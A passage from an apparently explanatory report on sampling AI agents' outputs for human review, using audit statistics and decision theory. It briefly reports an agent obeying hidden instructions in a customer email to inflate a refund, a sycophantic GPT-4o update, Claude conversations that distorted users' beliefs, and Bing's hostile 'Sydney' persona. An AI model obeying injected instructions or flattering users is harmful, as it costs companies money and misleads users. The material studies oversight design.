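
| Type of account | Median share of items with errors | Median share of dollars in those items |
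|---|---|---|
| Accounts receivable | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Inventory | 15.4% | 18.6% |

Error rates ranged from 0.4% to 8.9% of items in the middle half of the receivables audits, and from 7.3% to 39.9% in the middle half of the inventory audits. All the audits came from one large accounting firm. The researchers received data sets chosen because they contained many errors, so typical accounts probably have fewer.

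The share was higher by dollar because large items were wrong more often. In the constructed example, by contrast, the agent gets 4.7% of its actions wrong, but these account for only 1.2% of the stakes because most of its errors are in messages. Whether an AI system errs more on large items or small ones depends on the system, so a team needs to estimate its expected error from a pilot sample of its own work rather than from audit studies.

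The direction and size of errors also differed by type of account. Errors in receivables were mostly overstatements, and many accounts had a cluster of items that were 100% wrong. This can happen when a customer has paid in full but nobody has recorded the payment. Inventory was about as likely to be understated as overstated. A method designed for overstatements therefore suits some accounts much better than others, and the same is true of AI tasks.

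### How far to trust the bound

Simulations suggest that the Stringer bound is cautious. According to Swinamer, when auditors ask for 95% confidence, the bound often exceeds the true error nearly 100% of the time. As a result, an auditor may conclude that a sound account is materially wrong, then ask the client to change it or pay for more testing.

But simulations can't cover every possible pattern of errors. Pap and van Zuijlen (1996), in *On the asymptotic behaviour of the Stringer bound*, wrote that nobody had rigorously proved the bound valid or found a counterexample. Bickel proved a partial result in 1992, but for a sample of 60 it guarantees only about 4% confidence instead of 95%.

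Proving that tight bounds are valid for small samples is still difficult. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) proposes a bound, proves it for some distributions and supports it with simulations for others. Phan and Learned-Miller (2026), in *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers*, are developing a way for software to find and prove such bounds. They describe Gaffke's bound, another method that performs well, as unproven.

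Proven bounds exist, but they can be much looser. Hoeffding's bound holds for independent draws of any values between 0 and 1, including taintings. For 60 reviews without an error, it gives about $316,000 instead of $100,000, and lowering the bound to $100,000 would take about 600 reviews without an error.

A simpler option is to treat every error as a total loss. According to the National Academies report, the confidence level is then at least the stated 95%. Treating the 25% error this way raises the bound from $114,600 to $158,300. When every error is a total loss, as in the constructed example, this method gives the same answer as the Stringer bound, so the missing proof matters only for partial errors.

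Statisticians have also developed tighter bounds. For the multinomial bound, they sort taintings into classes, such as one for each cent of error per dollar, and find the largest total loss still compatible with the sample. For one 25% error in 100 draws, the National Academies report gives an upper limit of 2.99% of the account's value, compared with 3.38% for the Stringer bound. On stakes of $2 million, that is $59,800 instead of $67,600. The multinomial bound's true confidence level is unknown, although in one simulation study it was close to the intended 95%.

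Bayesian methods combine the sample with what auditors already believe about the errors. With one set of assumptions, a method by Cox and Snell gives an upper limit of 1.18% after 100 draws without an error, while the Stringer bound gives 2.95%. The difference comes from the assumptions, since the sample is the same. Swinamer compared several methods on real and simulated accounts and found that none was best in every case. A Bayesian method would be risky for a newly updated AI agent, because the old version's record may be a poor guide to the new one's errors.

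### Deciding when to stop

The 95% confidence level also depends on fixing the sample size in advance. Suppose the true loss is $100,000, every error is a total loss, and the team draws 60 items. If it finds one error, it extends the sample to 95, where an agent with one error would pass. If it has found two, it extends the sample to 126. An agent that should pass at most 5% of the time would then pass about 9% of the time.

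*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that lets auditors check the result after every item. The auditor chooses how narrow the range for the total error must be, then keeps drawing items in proportion to their recorded value until the range is that narrow.

The software tests each possible total error by starting with an imaginary $1 and betting against that total as the reviews come in. If that total is the true one, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The software can therefore rule out any total for which the money reaches $20. The auditor can stop at any time because the 5% limit covers the whole series of bets.

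Shekhar and colleagues also narrow the range with simple arithmetic, since the errors already found are certain and the unread items cannot lose more than their recorded value. In the constructed example, a team using this arithmetic alone would have to read all the changes, all the refunds and 4,000 of the messages to be certain that the unread items could not lose more than $100,000. Accepting a 5% risk reduces the number of reviews from 5,000 to 60, provided that the sample contains no errors.

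The method can use an AI system's predictions of which transactions are wrong, which lets the auditor stop sooner if the predictions track the actual errors. The software adjusts to give poor predictions little weight, so the result remains valid even when they are wrong. Drawing items in proportion to predicted error can reduce the number of reviews further, but this requires a guaranteed limit on how far the predictions can be from the truth, which a team rarely has for a new system.

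In simulations with invented transactions, sampling in proportion to value needed far fewer reviews than giving every item the same chance. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped fund the work. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses the same type of running limit to audit mislabeled data.

### Which AI tasks meet the conditions

These calculations assume that the items have a recorded value, that the list of items is complete, and that no item can lose more than its value. The table shows how well some common AI tasks fit these assumptions.

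| AI task | Recorded value | Is the list complete? | Is the loss capped at that value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying supplier invoices | Amount paid | Yes, if it comes from bank records | Usually |
| Issuing refunds | Amount refunded | It omits refunds that the agent wrongly refused | Yes for overpayments, no for underpayments |
| Recording sales or stock | Amount entered | It omits entries that the agent failed to make | Yes for overstatements, no for understatements |
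| Answering customers | None | Yes, for the answers sent | No |
| Changing software | None | Yes, if every change goes through version control | No |

Monetary unit sampling fits payments best. If an agent pays a $5,000 invoice that it should have rejected, the company loses at most $5,000, apart from the cost of recovering the money. There are exceptions, such as a small payment that breaks the law and leads to a large fine.

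The method's main weakness is that it is less likely to select refunds that were too small. Suppose the agent pays $40 to a customer who was owed $400. Sampling by the amount paid gives this refund a tenth of the chance of review that the correct refund would have had. If the sample does include it, the error is nine times the recorded value, a tainting of 900%, which the formulas do not allow for. A refund that the agent wrongly refused has a recorded value of zero, so it has no chance of selection.

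Lakis and Masiulevičius would test zero and negative values separately. They also mention a proposal to add a small constant to every zero value, much as Pinterest does with its risk scores. This gives a refused refund some chance of selection but doesn't limit its tainting. It is better to sample from customers' requests, using the amount requested as the value. The underpaid refund then counts as $400 with a tainting of 90%, and a wrongly refused one has a tainting of 100%. The list of requests also includes those the agent never answered. Auditors have the same difficulty with liabilities, where the main risk is that a company has left out some of its debts.

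Auditors often let understatements offset overstatements because they want the net error in an account. In Swinamer's example, the Stringer bound on an account of $10 million is $344,200, and subtracting the average understatement found in the sample reduces it to $304,200. Offsetting errors this way would be a mistake for most AI work. If an agent overpays one customer by $100 and underpays another by $100, the net error is zero but both payments are wrong. Shekhar and colleagues avoid this by measuring the size of each error regardless of its direction.

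Messages and changes to software or contracts have no recorded value, so a team has to estimate their stakes. For monetary unit sampling, an item's stakes should be its largest possible loss, not the average of its possible losses as advised earlier, because a tainting above 100% invalidates the bound. If a message assigned stakes of $20 could cause a loss of $150,000, a sample of 60 would miss it more than 99.9% of the time, and a clean sample would still give an upper bound of $100,000.

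*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes how researchers adapted the auditors' method to elections by sampling batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each could contain. As in accounting, most errors are zero or small, but a few can be large. An AI team could similarly calculate the largest possible loss from each action, but it would need more reviews. If those losses added up to twice the estimated stakes, a clean test against the same $100,000 limit would take 120 reviews instead of 60.

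For some actions, such as a software change that could expose every customer's data, nobody can set a credible upper limit on the loss. A team can still sample these actions in proportion to their estimated stakes to find errors and get a rough total, but it should not claim 95% confidence that losses are below some figure. In the constructed example, only the refunds have a recorded value, so the $100,000 bound is only as reliable as the stakes people assigned to the messages and class C changes.

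### What the calculation leaves to judgment

The PCAOB standard accepts selection in proportion to size as a way to draw a representative sample, but the sample represents dollars rather than items. In the constructed example, the agent gets 4.7% of its actions wrong, but on average only about 1.2% of the 60 draws would land on an error. A team that reported 1.2% as the agent's error rate would understate it by a factor of about four.

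Reviewers sometimes can't check a selected item because its records are missing. Under the standard, auditors need not pursue such an item if treating it as wrong would leave their conclusion unchanged. Otherwise, they should consider other ways to check it and whether the missing records suggest fraud. In the sample of 60, counting one action with missing records as a total loss would raise the bound to $158,300, so the team would need other evidence about that action. Replacing it with another item would hide any errors that tend to occur where the logging fails.

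A small error may also matter more than its effect on the bound suggests. Under the standard, discovering fraud ordinarily requires a broader investigation than discovering an error. Suppose reviewers find that an agent added $20 to a $400 refund because a customer's email contained hidden instructions. The tainting is only 5%, and the bound rises by about $2,900. But an attacker who can get $20 this way may be able to get much more, so the team should look for other cases before relying on any total.

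The 95% confidence level covers only sampling risk, the chance that the selected items are unrepresentative. It doesn't cover nonsampling risk, such as a reviewer reading a faulty contract change and approving it. If reviewers catch only 80% of the errors in the items they review, 60 clean reviews support an upper bound of $125,000, not $100,000, and the team would need 75 clean reviews to bring the bound back to $100,000. Auditors try to make nonsampling risk negligible through planning and supervision. An amended version of the standard's paragraph on this risk takes effect on December 15, 2026.

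Auditors can also accept more sampling risk when other checks would catch the same errors. An appendix to the standard starts with a 5% overall risk of missing a material misstatement. If the company's own controls and the auditor's other tests would each miss such a misstatement half of the time, the sample can have a 20% risk of missing it. In the constructed example, this would reduce the clean reviews needed from 60 to 33.

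An AI team could apply the same reasoning to payment limits and automated review, but the calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, and similar models may not. The team should keep the larger sample until it has measured how often the checks fail together.

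## Choosing reviews by the value of the information

An upper bound on a week's losses is useful only if someone would act differently after seeing it. If the people responsible for the agent would keep it running whether the bound was $100,000 or $158,300, the bound doesn't affect their decision, although the 60 reviews used to calculate it may still stop a few errors. Before choosing what to review, a team can ask what it would do after each possible finding.

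In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) showed how someone choosing under uncertainty can calculate a value for a sample before drawing it.

### Valuing a finding in advance

The calculation needs a list of the acts to choose between, the states of the world the decision maker thinks possible, and the results a sample might give. It also needs a probability for each state and result, and a number for how good each consequence would be. For each possible result, the analyst works out which act would be best. The value of the sample is the average value of those best acts, weighted by how likely each result is, minus the value of the best act without the sample. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this preposterior analysis, because it happens before anyone sees the results.

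In symbols, with a for the act, θ for the true state, z for the sample's result and u for the value of the outcome:

Expected value of perfect information = E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

Expected value of sample information = E[maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | z)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

E is an average weighted by probability, and maxₐ means choosing the best act. Perfect information would reveal the true state, so no sample can be worth more. Neither can have a negative value, because a team can always ignore what it learns.

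A review has no value if the same action would be best whatever the result, however high the stakes. For example, if an agent has sent $50,000 to an account from which nobody can recover it, checking whether the payment was a mistake is useful only if the answer would change how the team handles later payments.

Uncertainty alone is also a poor guide to value. In Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. The costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. The range of the rival bid is only twice as wide, but learning the bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the costs, because the company then knows how high it can bid and still win.

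In the simplest case, the team reviews one item before it takes effect and can either release it or block it. Without a review, the team would release it. The value of the review is then the item's expected loss, which is $73 for a class C change and $1 for a routine message. These figures assume that a finding affects only the item reviewed, but an error in one message may also be evidence about the other 8,999.

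### A worked example

Suppose that before reading any messages, the team thinks there is a 30% chance that a fault in the agent's instructions makes 5% of its messages wrong. Otherwise, no messages are wrong. The fault would cost $9,000 a week for four weeks, or $36,000, before the team found it during a rewrite of the instructions that it has already paid for. Repairing the instructions now would cost $12,000, whether or not they are faulty.

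Without reviews, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × $36,000 = $10,800, so it is slightly cheaper than paying $12,000 for the repair. If the team knew whether there was a fault, it would repair only when there was one, at an expected cost of 0.3 × $12,000 = $3,600. Perfect information is therefore worth $10,800 − $3,600 = $7,200.

A random sample of n messages misses an existing fault with probability 0.95ⁿ. Finding one error proves that the fault exists, so the team repairs it and saves $24,000. Finding none makes the fault less likely, so the team waits, as it would have done anyway. The value of the sample is:

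0.3 × $24,000 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) = $7,200 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

| Messages read | Chance of detecting an existing fault | Value of the sample | Cost at $10 a review | Net value | Value of the last review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | $2,890 | $100 | $2,790 | $227 |
| 20 | 64% | $4,620 | $200 | $4,420 | $136 |
| 45 | 90% | $6,480 | $450 | $6,030 | $38 |
| 70 | 97% | $7,000 | $700 | $6,300 | $10 |
| 100 | 99% | $7,160 | $1,000 | $6,160 | $2 |
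| 200 | over 99.9% | $7,200 | $2,000 | $5,200 | $0.01 |

The best sample is about 70 messages, with a net value of about $6,300. Each review is worth $100 on average because repairing the fault prevents hundreds of errors. Reading a message only to catch the error in it is worth just $1, even if the fault exists. The first 30 or so messages are worth more than reading a class C change. If the team can do only 200 reviews, reading 70 messages instead of 70 refunds gives up $560 in averted refund losses and gains about $7,000.

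After 70 clean messages, the chance that the fault exists has fallen from 30% to about 1.2%, and the next review is worth only $14. If the team repeated the same sample every week, it would waste most of the later reviews unless the agent had changed.

Raiffa and Schlaifer distinguish between valuing a whole sample in advance and deciding after each result whether another observation is worth its cost. The second approach does slightly better here. The team reads one message at a time and stops at the first error. If it finds none, it stops after 77 messages, when the next review would be worth less than $10. On average it reads about 60 messages, and the net value is roughly $6,460.

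Stopping early in this way does not invalidate the calculation. In the test of the $100,000 limit, by contrast, extending a sample after seeing an error raised the chance of passing a bad agent. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that someone drawing a conclusion usually needs to know only how many successes and failures there were, not whether the experimenter had planned that number or ran out of money. The 1.2% figure is the same whether or not the stop was planned, but it depends on the 30% starting point, which the auditors' bound does not need.

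### How the details change the answer

A small sample can be worth nothing even when a larger one is worth a lot. If the repair cost $3,000 instead of $12,000, the team's best choice without reviews would be to repair at once. Reviews would help only if they led the team to skip the repair. After 30 clean messages the chance of a fault is still 8.4%, so waiting would cost an expected $3,030 and the team would repair anyway. Those 30 reviews would cost $300 and could not change the decision. But a sample of 77 would have a net value of about $1,140. A team that tried a few reviews to test whether they were useful would wrongly conclude that they were not.

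Delay also reduces the value of the information. If the results arrive after a week, the fault has cost $9,000, and a repair saves only a net $15,000. Perfect information is then worth $4,500 instead of $7,200. After three weeks it is worth nothing, because the repair costs more than the $9,000 still to be lost.

The example also makes detection unrealistically easy, since a single error proves that there is a fault. Suppose instead that 1% of messages are wrong without the fault and 6% with it. With a sample of 70 messages, the best rule would be to repair the instructions after finding three or more errors. The team would sometimes repair instructions that were fine and sometimes miss the fault, and the sample would be worth about $5,500 instead of $7,000.

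Valuing each item separately and adding up the results would miss all of this. That method works when each review informs only its own decision, as with most class C changes, but a team looking for a common cause has to value the sample as a whole.

### Ranking answers by whether a reviewer can fix them

Park and colleagues rank answers by a simplified form of this criterion. Their score uses risk times ease of correction as a proxy for the chance that a review changes something, weights that chance by impact, and divides the result by cost.

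In the main test, where 20% of the answers could be reviewed, choosing answers by the full score caught hardly any more wrong ones than choosing by risk alone, but more of those caught could be repaired. The share of wrong answers left after repair fell from 88.1% to 71.6%.

Weighted by severity, however, the share of error left unread rose from 54.9% to 66.8%. The values that Park and colleagues assigned to five kinds of error show where the full score sent the reviews:

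| Kind of error | Ease of correction | Impact | Product | Share left unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 6.7% |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise for a fall | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50.0% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78.3% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 62.5% |
| Claim that applies too broadly | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

An overbroad claim has twice the impact of a wrong number but less than a fifth of the priority, and reviewers in the simulation never saw one. But a reference ranking that used knowledge of which answers were wrong to put the most severe first left 97.7% of the wrong answers unrepaired, because the benchmark treats wrong conclusions as impossible to repair.

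That assumption may be too strict. In a separate pilot with 100 answers, repairs succeeded for 73% of the wrong conclusions. If reviewers can fix wrong conclusions that often, the score should rank them much higher, and the measured advantage of the full ranking would change.

Park and colleagues rate ease of correction by how explicit the evidence is and how clear the right correction is, and they tested how much their results depend on these two ratings. Raising both by 0.2 for every kind of error made the full score slightly worse than risk alone (88.8% left after repair, compared with 88.1%). When they instead changed the ratings at random, the full score did better than risk alone every time with changes of up to 0.1, 94.3% of the time with changes of up to 0.2, and 84.3% with changes of up to 0.3. The ranking therefore tolerates moderate errors in the ratings, provided that they don't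 all go the same way.

The main test had no human reviewers. Park and colleagues also say that treating the score as an expected benefit would require accurate probabilities, meaningful ratios between the ratings, and losses that can be added together. The last condition fails whenever errors share a cause, because the team learns little from a second faulty message produced by the same template.

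Dividing value by review time has a smaller weakness. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes. Checking one contract would take 40 minutes and be worth $100, while checking each of two others would take 30 minutes and be worth $70. The first has the highest value per minute, but choosing it leaves no time for either of the others, which together are worth $140. The problem nearly disappears when there are many short reviews.

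Another shortcut is to review the verdicts that could easily have gone the other way. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied comparisons between pairs of AI responses that people had rated on four criteria. They treated a verdict as unsettled if the permitted ways of weighting the criteria did not all pick the same winner. Sending the unsettled verdicts to review would mean checking 8.3% of all verdicts and would cover 54% of the errors about which response was better. Rankings trained on past errors did about as well when selecting the same number of verdicts. Pan and colleagues note that they counted the errors sent to reviewers, not the corrections reviewers would make or the time they would need.

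### Asking people about part of a judgment

A reviewer may not need to check everything about an item. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. They had a language model score all ten and studied which few to put to a human reviewer as well. The aim was to predict the average score the paper's reviewers had given it.

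When an error costs its square, the value of information is the reduction in the variance of whatever one is trying to predict. With a simple linear model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is:

Value = (effect on the overall score)² × (variance in the human's rating that the AI's scores cannot predict)

If the model rates every paper's clarity two points too high, subtracting two points removes the error without asking a person. If it rates every paper's originality as 7, its rating carries no information, and a person's view could help. An aspect's effect on the overall score also matters. An aspect with an effect of 0.1 and an unpredictable variance of 4 has a value of 0.04 (0.1² × 4), while one with an effect of 0.5 and an unpredictable variance of 0.5 has a value of 0.125 (0.5² × 0.5).

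Tan and colleagues tested this rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. GPT-5-mini's direct scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were off by 1.87 points on average. A statistical model that used GPT-5-mini's ratings of ten aspects of each paper reduced the error to about 0.70. Adding human ratings of three aspects reduced it to 0.475, about the same as using human ratings of all ten (0.481). With two other language models, the error with three human-rated aspects was within 0.013 of the error with all ten.

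Plausible alternatives did much worse. Asking about two or three aspects at random increased the error by 0.08 to 0.17 points. Asking about the aspects on which the AI and the reviewer were likely to disagree most was also worse, because a large disagreement can be consistent and therefore easy to correct. Choosing aspects only by their effect on the score was often worse than choosing at random.

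With a budget of three, the rule always selected the paper's originality, its significance and the evidence for its claims. A reviewer could put those three aspects on a checklist and do just as well without calculating anything for each paper. More elaborate versions of the rule that adapted to each paper did no better. In other fields the best aspects to check may vary more from item to item, but a team should try a fixed checklist before building anything more complicated.

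The rule never selected ethics. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed it, so the human ratings hardly varied and the formula had almost nothing to predict. Tan and colleagues would still have the conference decide in advance that a person always assesses ethics, since they don't take this result to mean that ethical review has little value. Doing so adds one question and changed the prediction error by at most 0.0071. This applies the idea of a certainty tier to parts of an item. For a change to a contract, a team might always have someone check who receives the money, even if that has been right a thousand times in a row.

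These results probably overstate what the method would achieve in use. The researchers had no separate human ratings of the ten aspects, so they used a language model to extract them from the same written reviews whose scores they were trying to predict. In the original test, adding human ratings of two aspects closed 92% to 96% of the gap between using the AI's ratings alone and combining them with all ten human ratings. This fell to 86% to 94% when the researchers used one reviewer's ratings to predict the other reviewers' scores. The average score also may not be a good measure of a paper's quality.

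Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved. A reviewer has to read most of a paper before commenting on its originality, so answering three questions instead of ten takes more than 30% of the time needed for all ten. The saving would be larger where parts of a document can be reviewed separately. For example, a reviewer can check the price in a contract without reading the liability clauses.

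### Learning the allocation while spending the budget

All these calculations require knowing where the AI is unreliable, and a team deploying a new system usually does not know this. The method by Ye and colleagues estimates it while dividing a budget of human answers among survey questions. Collecting another human answer to correct the AI's predictions is like doing another review.

For each question, the method calculates how much one more answer would reduce the error in the estimate per dollar:

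Benefit of the next answer = (importance × remaining variance) / (cost × answers so far²)

The remaining variance is the variation in people's answers that the AI's predictions don't explain. Suppose two questions are equally important and cost the same to review, but one has a remaining variance of 4 and the other has 1. After ten answers to each, the next answer is worth 0.04 for the first question and 0.01 for the second, so it goes to the first. Once the first has 20 answers, the next answer is worth 0.01 for either question. Repeating this step leads to Neyman allocation, even if the variances aren't known beforehand.

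Each question's importance weight describes how quickly the cost of an error grows with its size, which depends on the decision the estimate is used for. If a company uses the estimate to set a price or a staffing level, a small error costs little, and an error twice as large costs about four times as much. People have to supply the weight, because the survey answers don't contain information about how much money depends on them.

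A question may look easy only because its first few answers happened to agree. The method therefore adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimated variance and reduces that allowance as answers accumulate. In simulations with 100 questions and 2,000 answers, the method's expected error was 3.4% higher than that of an allocation based on the true variances, while an equal split's was 36.4% higher.

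In the real survey, an AI predicted the answers of more than 2,000 people using what was already known about each person. With 2,000 answers to collect, the adaptive method's error was only 2.7% lower than that of an equal split. With fewer than about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question, the equal split was better.

Much of the trouble came from questions with two possible answers. If the first few people all give the same answer, the question appears to have no variation, and the method stops sampling it while the estimate is still poor. The problem is more severe when people review AI outputs for rare errors. If a team in the constructed example began with three reviews from each class, it would find no errors in any class about 80% of the time. The estimated variance would then be zero in every class, leaving only the allowance for uncertainty and the importance weights to guide the next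 review. It is safer to start with a split based on stakes and adjust it after reviewers have found a reasonable number of errors.

In the constructed scenarios, the error was 3.2% to 15.4% lower than with an equal split when only importance varied, and up to 40% lower when cost and difficulty varied with it. The survey had no real data on what each answer was worth. Ye and colleagues also drew all the answers from a fixed set, so the results don't show how well the method would follow an AI system that changed during the survey.

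### How much the guesses matter

The 30% in the worked example is a guess, so critics can reasonably ask why a team should trust a calculation based on it. Raiffa and Schlaifer reply that anyone who chooses a sample size already relies on such judgments without stating them. They complain that statisticians treat 0.05 and 0.95 with "superstitious awe" while giving little thought to the consequences of being wrong. In their view, a responsible decision maker's probabilities usually reflect much objective evidence, and writing them down makes the decision more objective.

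That reply is convincing for a factory manager with years of records, but less so for a team that has just deployed an agent. A better defence is that the answer often doesn't depend much on the guess. The table shows what happens if the team reads 70 messages because it estimated a probability of 30%, but the right probability was different.

| Right probability of a fault | Best sample | Net value of the best sample | Net value of reading 70 |
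|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | $110 | −$230 |
| 10% | 49 | $1,720 | $1,630 |
| 30% | 70 | $6,300 | $6,300 |
| 50% | 80 | $5,000 | $4,970 |

If the chance of a fault is between 10% and 50%, the wrong guess costs the team less than $100. Even at 2%, the team loses only about $340 compared with the best sample. Reading some messages is worthwhile unless the chance is below about 0.8%. The team has to decide whether the fault is a realistic possibility, which is easier than deciding whether its probability is 20% or 30%.

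The more serious problem is that the calculation ignores faults nobody has thought of, because it gives a probability of zero to anything missing from its initial list of possible states. If the agent has begun to give legal advice to customers and no one has considered that it might, reviews get no credit for being able to reveal it. A team can partly protect itself by spending some of its budget on items chosen at random and asking reviewers to report anything unexpected, even if it is unrelated to the question they are testing.

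The effort of calculating is easier to control. Raiffa and Schlaifer would use formal analysis only where the decision maker expects it to be worth the effort, after intuition has narrowed the options to a few reasonable choices. Ten minutes of analysis to decide whether to read a $1 message would cost more than the message is worth, but that time could settle how many of the week's 9,000 messages to read, with up to $7,200 at stake. The team can usually work out the value of perfect information quickly, and can stop there if it is less than the cost of a few reviews.

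### Errors that are hard to fix

The test by Park and colleagues could lead reviewers to neglect severe errors. If reviewers favor whatever they can correct in a minute, they may spend their time on wrong digits while misleading conclusions reach the public.

Most of this bias comes from multiplying by a correctability score from 0 to 1. Subtracting the cost of repair in dollars gives a different result. Suppose that repairing a faulty class C change takes $500 of an expert's time instead of a few minutes. At a 0.5% error rate, reading one change has an expected benefit of 0.005 × ($14,600 − $500) = $70.50, compared with $73 if the repair were free. The repair cost makes little difference because the loss is so much larger. If nobody can repair a change, blocking it loses only the benefit a correct version would have brought. A review has zero value only when the team can't repair the item,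 block it, warn anyone, or act differently next time.

An organization also partly chooses its own options. If reviewers can respond to a misleading report only by correcting a figure, reviews of its conclusions will score low because reviewers can't act on what they find. Letting reviewers withdraw the report would raise the value of those reviews, even with the same AI system and number of staff.

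Some reasons for review don't involve a later decision. A regulator may require that a person read every loan refusal, or customers may care that someone looked at their case. Raiffa and Schlaifer's method can include such benefits because it assigns a value to the whole combination of experiment, result, act and state, so the experiment (here, the review) can matter for its own sake. But a team has to add these benefits explicitly, and will leave them out if it counts only averted losses.

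## Harm that adds up across low-stakes outputs

In the constructed example, routine messages have the lowest stakes of the three classes but account for the largest share of expected loss, $9,000 of the $23,500 a week (38%). A team that ranks items by stakes, or by expected loss per item, would need to review more than 1,000 items a week to reach the first routine message.

This ranking is correct for any one message. Reading all 9,000 would cost $90,000 and avert $9,000. But once reviewers have used their 200 reviews on 100 class C changes and 100 refunds, messages account for 58% of the $15,400 in expected losses that remain. Over a year, the expected losses from messages add up to $468,000. As a team gets better at catching large errors, a growing share of its losses comes from small ones, and the team needs a way to reduce those losses other than reading every message.

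### How small harms accumulate

Many small errors can add up even if they are unrelated. If each message independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the weekly total varies little. In about 95% of weeks, between 410 and 490 messages are wrong, at a cost of $8,200 to $9,800, so it is unlikely that any week will be bad enough to prompt an investigation.

Errors can also share a cause. Suppose instead that each week there is a 5% chance that a bad update makes all 9,000 messages wrong. The expected loss is still $9,000 a week, but the team loses nothing in 19 weeks out of 20 and $180,000 in the other, which is nine times the tolerable loss of $20,000. A table of expected losses would look the same in both cases. This kind of fault is easy to find, though, because every message contains it.

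Switching to another company's model may not remove a shared fault. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. The harm from Sydney itself was small, but users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior in models from other companies.

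A shared fault is harder to see when it shifts every output slightly in the same direction. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that language models judge scientific papers too favorably and are swayed by polished writing. Their rule for choosing what people should check gives little weight to a uniform bias. This is reasonable if applicants compete for a fixed number of places, because the ranking stays the same. But if an AI scores every grant application half a point too high and the pass mark is 6, every application that deserves between 5.5 and 6 passes by mistake. Random errors of the same size would wrongly pass some applications and wrongly fail others.

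Some harm builds up in the people who use a system. Asking an AI assistant to write one difficult message to a relative does no damage, but someone who does this for years may end up in relationships that don't reflect what they care about. A reviewer couldn't detect this harm from any single message.

Items can also be small because someone has split up a large action to avoid review, which calls for different defenses.

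### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had led one in 10,000 of them to make a decision they regretted, that would have been 50,000 people. Neither of OpenAI's accounts estimates how many people the update harmed.

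OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. This update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent information. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies, to the signals that reward the model during training. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

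Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. Some staff who spent time talking to the model worried about its change in tone and style, and some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while, but no test in the release process measured it.

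OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it now says was the wrong decision. Staff monitored how people used the model and what they said about it for two days after the release. By Sunday, April 27, they could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

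Someone reviewing individual replies would probably have missed the problem, because a supportive reply contains no obvious error. The trial collected results from many users but didn't reveal it either, because it measured whether people liked the replies, and flattery can make people like them more.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It has also committed to blocking a release over a behavior problem even if testers' impressions are the only evidence and the user trial looks good. The second change seems more useful against the next fault of this kind, for which there may be no test.

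### Rare effects in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a related kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It examined how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. A Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", and the researchers checked its ratings against human labels.

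Anthropic reports that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, compared with one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases of each kind occurred in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. At those rates, a week's sample of 1.5 million conversations would include about 1,150 with severe potential to distort beliefs and more than 20,000 mild cases of each kind.

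These conversations could cause harm, but the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. Some conversations contained evidence that users had acted. Some users had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

User ratings would not have helped reviewers find these conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgments or advice, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favorably.

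Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic cannot explain the rise. Users may have changed how they use Claude, or different users may have started giving feedback.

### When people can keep correcting the system

If people can correct small errors quickly, the errors may never add up to much. AI alignment researchers call a setting low-stakes when no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Developers then don't need to anticipate every difficult case. The system may do badly on a new kind of request, but they can retrain it on those requests before the losses become serious.

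The argument also has a mathematical form. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can gain or lose, k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from any one of them, and T the total number of decisions. Compare the system with one that has the right aims throughout. For a well-understood class of learning problems, the total shortfall is at most proportional to:

ρ × k × √T

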